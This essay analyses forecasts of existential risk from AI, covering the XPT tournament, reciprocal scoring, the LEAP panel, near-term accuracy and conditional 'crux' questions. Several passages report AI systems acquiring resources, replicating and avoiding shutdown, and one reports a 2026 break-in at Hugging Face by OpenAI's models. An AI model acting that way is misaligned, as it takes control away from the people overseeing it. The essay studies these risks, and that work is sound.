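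Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The researchers support this explanation with their finding that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

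Participants have more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organizers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. According to the same discussion, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, which would leave 72 superforecasters and 39 experts.

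These complaints make the lack of convergence weaker evidence that the disagreement cannot be resolved. They don't fully explain the lack of convergence, since the institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. People who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is may influence many of the estimates, and discussing AI alone would do little to change that sense.

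Alexander, who was not a participant, lowered his estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing the results. He described this as the lowest he could make himself go.

### Better judges, or better acquainted?

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

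One reading is that these people have better judgment. Predicting what others think requires understanding arguments you don't share, which should also help with forecasting. The institute's summary cites evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also do better on short-range questions. If the same is true of forecasts about 2100, the low estimates deserve more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, which weakens this argument.

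On the other reading, the score partly measures how well forecasters know each other's views. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, but knowing each other's views doesn't make them right about AI.

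This explains why superforecasters beat experts, but it does not obviously explain why high scorers within each group gave lower estimates. People projecting their own views onto others could explain some of that. Karger and colleagues found in the 2025 paper that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If a worried expert believes 20% and assumes that others are nearly as worried, she will score poorly even if the true risk is 20%. The best-scoring experts would then be those whose own views happened to be typical, and their median of 0.24% is indeed close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

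Projection fits the superforecasters less well. Their top scorers' 0.088% is below the medians of both the superforecasters and the experts, so projecting their own views would have made their predictions worse. They must have known that others were more worried than they were, which is some evidence for the first reading, at least with regard to understanding other people.

The samples are also very small. The top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people, so the 0.24% median is one person's answer. The top fifth of superforecasters had 16. It would be reasonable to lower one's estimate a little because of these results, but not to replace 3% with 0.24%.

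### When the published median becomes the answer

Reciprocal scoring has a further problem if organizers repeat it. Once a tournament has published a median of 0.38%, forecasters in the next one can most easily predict each other's answers by looking up that figure. Like the result of Bob's and Charlie's quick search, it is a number that everyone can find and knows the others can find. The second tournament could then produce a similar median without anyone having thought about the question again.

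Something similar can happen within a single tournament. *Deep Analysis*, the AI system Claude's comparison of two versions of the XPT paper, quotes outside evaluators who asked whether showing participants "prior forecasts" had anchored their answers. It also quotes the 2025 paper's suggestion that future participants give their judgments anonymously, because people find it easier to abandon a position they haven't taken in public.

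Karger hopes to track forecasts of existential risk over time, much as economists have surveyed expectations of inflation since the 1960s. But statisticians publish the actual rate of inflation every month, so a forecaster who copies an outdated consensus is soon shown to be wrong. No comparable data will correct a consensus on extinction. Organizers could at least measure how much the old consensus influences new forecasts by showing the earlier medians to a random half of the new participants, after collecting everyone's first answers.

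### The wording error of 2025

Forecasts about forecasters are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it gave the panel's members three detailed scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

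The panel had actually been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. A footnote described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panelists would choose a given scenario. After a commenter noticed the problem, titotal gave an example showing how much the answers can differ.

Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid". If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

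0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.21 + 0.15 = 36%

Her belief is 23% and her answer is 36%, without any inconsistency on her part. The same sum works for the question that LEAP really asked if 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" in each case. It also works backwards. Someone with these views of the panel who answers 23% must believe that the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%:

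(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.04

Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned like this. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one respondent later said he had misread the question and given his own probability of rapid progress. The 23% figure probably mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is true, but it can't show what the respondents meant. Karger also defended the original question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. He added that asking about the panel gets useful information even from a member who will say "rapid" whatever happens, and that one flawed question out of 18 doesn't affect the report's main findings.

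He is right about the main findings, and LEAP does need a question that can be scored. The point about the stubborn member is less convincing, because an answer about the panel mixes a view of AI with a view of the panel. One person might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts her colleagues to recognize it. Another might answer 50% because he thinks they will choose at random. The XPT avoided this by asking people separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others' forecasts, and titotal recommends much the same for LEAP. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody would score, and then predict the vote, which the institute could check in 2030.

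## Whether short-term accuracy shows whose long-term forecast to trust

The XPT and LEAP also asked about events only a few years away, and organizers can score those forecasts against what happened. If the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts had similar views about extinction, that would be a reason to trust those views more. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern once enough XPT questions had resolved.

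### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions concerned nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, compared the forecasts with the outcomes. It measured differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which show how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median did better than about 84% of participants.

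Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

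Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. With only a few unlikely events to forecast, even someone who gives the right small probabilities will usually score worse than a rule that always assigns 0%. The no-change rule is useless for forecasting extinction, because it would score perfectly every year until extinction happened.

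Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median removes errors that differ from person to person, but it couldn't correct the AI forecasts, because nearly all the participants underestimated progress.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

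For four AI benchmarks, the institute reported how much probability each group had given to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
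| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a product about 65 times as large as the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favor the experts by 65 to 1. But all four came from the same surge in language models. If they count as a single result, the odds are only about 2.5 to 1, and the right odds are probably much closer to that.

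Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

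The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two groups' overall scores may be nearly equal partly because these differences canceled out. The experts might have scored higher than the superforecasters if the tournament had included more questions about AI, and lower if it had included more about hydrogen.

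People were already underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before the XPT. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023, and forecasters had thought the progress that AI made on the MATH benchmark very unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters made the largest errors and still underestimated progress in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

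The bias doesn't extend to everything about AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasts on Metaculus were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of publications, and showed no bias when pooled. Forecasts for 2025 also did better than the XPT's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one exception, a hacking benchmark called Cybench, for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which is a mistake about companies rather than about what AI can do.

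### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast well were about as worried about extinction as people who had forecast badly.

This makes a strong connection unlikely, but a moderate one could have escaped notice. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller:

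observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in short-term accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. The share could easily be that low, because there were only 38 questions and those about AI mostly tested a single judgment about the speed of progress.

The participants were also all fairly good forecasters compared with the public. Even if poor forecasters tend to misjudge extinction, we couldn't see that in a group with few of them. Adding members of the public would widen the range of skill, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was either 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the format of the question, so it is hard to know which to use.

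On this evidence, the superforecasters' record is no reason to prefer their 0.38% estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 to the experts' 3%. The experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks more accurately, but that doesn't establish their 3% estimate, because those predictions, like Pinker's failed ones, were only about what AI can do.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

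### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP is newer than the XPT, but readers can already check some of its forecasts against events. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance for 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts were above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

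AI solved two of the problems within about 15 months, first Navier–Stokes and then the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude on November 20, 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

The question's resolution rules complicate the impression that the panel was far too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, recognises the solution. The Clay institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027.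 When that deadline passes, he will almost certainly receive an excellent Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline.

The 2030 forecasts are hard to judge for the same reason. The only problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years to be officially accepted after publication, though a computer-checked proof should leave less to argue about. A panelist who gave a 50% chance of an AI proof by 2028, and a 40% chance that the Clay institute would then accept it by 2030, would have answered 20% without being very skeptical about AI. The 2040 forecasts are harder to defend, because a delay of a few years matters much less by then.

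Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Google's rivals produced the proofs, but Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. Murphy and colleagues had emphasized that the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies. In this case the company leader did better, though a fair comparison should also count company leaders' failed predictions.

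### The time-horizon forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 80%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can work. The tasks are mostly in software.

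Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast, and it meant that more than four-fifths of the rise experts expected over eight months had happened in 18 days.

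The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. It had recently been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to more than six by the end of the year. As with Cybench, extending the trend would have given a higher forecast than the experts' median.

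METR had warned that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, it updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence that the abilities needed for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. These abilities are clearly improving, but the new tasks make it harder to compare a new horizon measurement with a forecast from the spring.

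Estimates of individual models' horizons are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites one model with an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours therefore means little, but the difference between doubling every four months and every seven is much too large to be explained by errors in the human times.

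### Does underestimating capability mean underestimating danger?

The simplest argument that it does starts from people whose low estimates depended on slow progress. At the end of the XPT, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and experts gave 16%, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Dividing each group's median for extinction by 2100 by these figures gives a rough idea of how dangerous they thought such AI would be:

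- Superforecasters: 0.38% / 3.8% = 10%
- Experts: 3% / 16% ≈ 19%

The division is crude, because the deadlines differ and few experts answered the question about transformative AI. But it suggests that much of the eightfold gap between the groups came from disagreement about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. By spring 2026, the median LEAP superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI as LEAP defines it need not be transformative, but someone who raised their probability of powerful AI from 3.8% to 80%, and still saw a 10% chance of extinction if it arrived, would now put the overall risk of extinction at 8%.

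Faster progress could also make powerful AI more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that when dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, the safeguards against them lag behind. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of help from AI itself. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected this, and thinks a runaway version of this process would probably kill everyone. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong the estimate is.

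One reply is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do outside them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Taking power from humanity would presumably involve a lot of messy work like this. If AI is still weak at such work, a forecaster could have been badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad and still roughly right about the danger so far.

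Experience with stronger models can also lower an estimate. Someone who thought in 2022 that Olympiad gold was a long way off, and that an AI able to win it would already be killing people on a large scale, underestimated the speed of progress and overestimated the danger. People can also come to expect more powerful AI without becoming pessimistic about it. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 more than its experts did, yet 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Someone can expect a positive effect and still see a substantial risk of catastrophe, which the panel forecast separately in its next wave.

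If AI is progressing faster than forecasters expected, how much their risk estimates should rise depends on why those estimates were low. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions had already put 72% on dangerous AI being feasible and worth building, so raising that to 100% would increase their direct estimate only from 1% to about 1.4%. For the XPT's superforecasters, the same kind of correction could multiply the estimate by around 20. The case for a large revision is also stronger for near deadlines than for 2100, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 is believable only if AI capable of causing it is almost certain not to exist by then.

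## Finding the causes of disagreement with conditional forecasts

One way to find out why an estimate is low is to ask what would raise it. Two people who disagree about extinction by 2100 can each estimate how likely some other event is by an earlier date, such as 2030, and how likely extinction would be if that event happened and if it didn't. Forecasters call the question about the earlier event a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of extinction risk.

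### What a crux is worth

Write U for the distant catastrophe and C for the nearer event. Anyone whose forecasts are coherent must satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Today's estimate is therefore the average of the two estimates the person would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So nobody can expect, on balance, to become more worried. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a forecaster who realized this during their study. The forecaster saw a 50% chance of changing their estimate within seven years, almost certainly upward, so they concluded that their current estimate must be too low and planned to multiply it by ten.

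The identity also limits how likely someone with a low estimate can think it is that their estimate will rise a lot. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will end up at 1% or higher.

An ideal crux would settle nearly the whole dispute. In an example from the same study, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement about extinction comes almost entirely from their disagreement about growth, so they would nearly agree about extinction by 2030, when they would know whether the growth had happened.

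The cruxes the researchers found were much weaker. The best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these answers.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
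| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Finding the abilities would push the two further apart, and not finding them would bring them closer. The researchers weight the two cases with a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The crux is worth one point out of 22.7. (They report 1.2 points, because they measured disagreement with log scores, found that it fell by 5.35%, and applied that percentage to the gap.)

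Yael and Blake should also value the crux differently. By the identity, Yael expects her own estimate to stay at 22.9% on average, so she expects practically no narrowing. Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than she does, so he expects her estimate to fall by:

(31.5% − 15%) × (30.5 − 19.4 points) ≈ 1.8 points

A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a dispute only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is and learning whether it happens would greatly change at least one person's forecast. If they agree about how likely it is, neither expects the other's forecast to change, however dramatic the event would be.

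### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, partly to answer complaints that participants in its 2022 tournament had barely engaged with each other. It recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, found mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

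The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

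Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates explained that governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously. One skeptic doubled their estimate because most other people's were higher.

The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups hadn't understood each other, and they found moderate evidence against it, since each side could summarize most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' account of the worried group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Carlsmith and Lifland had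 the same dispute over whether to multiply the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, so the skeptics may have missed something central.

### The strongest cruxes

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into questions. Participants spent ten minutes each on most of the forecasts and about an hour each on four others. The table gives median answers for some questions, with the worried group first in each cell.

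| Event by 2030 | Probability | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
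| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |

(The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to satisfy the identity.)

Each group would change its mind mainly if people like its own members did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects evidence more than deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably learned something. But the median skeptic would learn nothing if leading alignment researchers changed their minds, which suggests that the skeptics don't trust those researchers' reasoning.

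The same question would probably widen the gap. The estimate of Riley, a worried participant, would fall from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried, while Claire, a skeptic, gave 1%. Someone who agrees with Claire about the researchers should therefore expect Riley's estimate to rise.

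To compare cruxes, the study measured how much each answer would improve a person's expected log score. Let D(*a*, *b*) be the expected gain from reporting *a* instead of *b* when the true probability is *a*:

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The value of a crux is then:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20%. She gives a crux a 35% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether the crux will happen would give her only 2.1% of the maximum, which is what she would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The question would still have ranked among the worried group's best. For participants' single most informative questions, the median value was about 5% of the maximum for the worried group and 10% for the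 skeptics.

Learning the answers to several popular questions would not have changed the median person's estimate of extinction risk in either group. These questions included whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before companies release AI systems.

These conditional estimates can change a lot with more thought. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant would have raised their estimate to 37% if this happened. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Presumably the extra time led some of them to think about how governments would respond to such disasters. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction in which an event moves the estimates, the ranking of the weaker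 cruxes can't mean much.

### Longer horizons and different worldviews

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the worried group. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics expected a long tail of jobs that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and possibly a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

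The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| Period | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement shrinks over longer horizons and for broader harms. How much each change contributes depends on the measure. On the original question, the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. Broadening the outcome cuts that ratio to less than five, and then extending the horizon to 1,000 years cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, broadening the outcome widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon narrows it, to 10. Nobody has shown that people can forecast even to 2100, so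 the 1,000-year figures are better evidence of what participants believe about AI than of what will happen.

Some of the skeptics' comments make it harder to call them complacent. One skeptic thought a 1% risk was high, and another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived, and they gave such arguments more weight. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

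This may be right, but the study only covered AI. One commenter on the institute's summary objected that trusting long arguments is a worldview only if people do it on other subjects too, and might otherwise be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. A third thought that an argument that can't persuade good forecasters to estimate the risk at even 1% is probably not good enough. That is a fair comment on how persuasive the arguments are, but a participant who distrusts all long arguments would also reject a correct one. Running the same exercise on an unrelated controversy, as the researchers suggest, would help distinguish these possibilities.

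### Which cruxes have already happened

At least one of the events appears to have happened. The participants forecast whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Millennium Prize Problem and one of Hilbert's problems, and AI proved it in November 2026. The question requires only that a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy agree that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution, whereas LEAP's version requires the Clay institute's approval.

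The skeptics had given this event a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so it favors the skeptics as forecasters by two to one. By both groups' own estimates, it should hardly affect anyone's view of the risk. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group put it at 20% and 23.8%, respectively.

Another crux is whether an AI system will forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The worried group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. If it happens, the median skeptic would double their estimate of the risk, but only to 0.2%. It may happen soon. By February 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a public benchmark by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said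 About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report differs greatly from that summary.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is relevant to the best crux but doesn't settle it, because evaluators would have to conclude that models can replicate, acquire resources and escape shutdown outside a controlled environment. Hacking counts as power-seeking in a different question, which asks whether a developer will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power.

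The study's forecasts end in 2023, so they can't show whether participants have since changed their minds as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt it, because the worried group had mostly said that particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet several lowered them during the project in response to political attention to AI. People may also update less than the news seems to warrant. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when LEAP, which has a different panel, repeated a question in 2026 about the scale of AI's impact, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their 2025 answer.

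### Conditional trees

The best of 250 ideas closes only a twentieth of the gap, perhaps because the questions were poor. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer asked each person to name a plausible event that would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then to suppose it had happened and say what would matter next. The answers form a tree that branches at each event. The team turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

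The team compared some of these interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Across all deadlines, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. This is a weak test, however, because nobody chose the popular questions for how informative they are about extinction.

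The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. But it is informative partly because the event it describes is already most of the way to disaster, which makes it too late to be a very useful warning. The second most informative question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

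As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also learned a lot from questions about alignment. McCaslin and colleagues caution that their experts were all highly worried and their superforecasters relatively skeptical, so the difference may come from the two groups' views of the risk rather than their professions. Eight raters are also too few to rank 75 questions reliably.

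### What experts forecast in 2026

LEAP asks a larger panel for forecasts that are conditional on the speed of AI progress. Its ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. The last column shows the AI experts' medians from the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold but no scenarios.

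| AI catastrophe by | 2026, slow progress | 2026, rapid progress | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

If an expert holds these conditional estimates, and their estimate for moderate progress falls between them, their overall estimate of the risk by 2100 must be between 2% and 10%. That is below the 12% of 2022, but the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figures came from a small group that held months of discussion and included many people interested in existential risk. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's experts include economists and people from the technology industry as well as computer scientists. The 2030 forecasts also cover different periods, about eight years in the older one and four in the newer one.

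The median expert also estimated a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute divided each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

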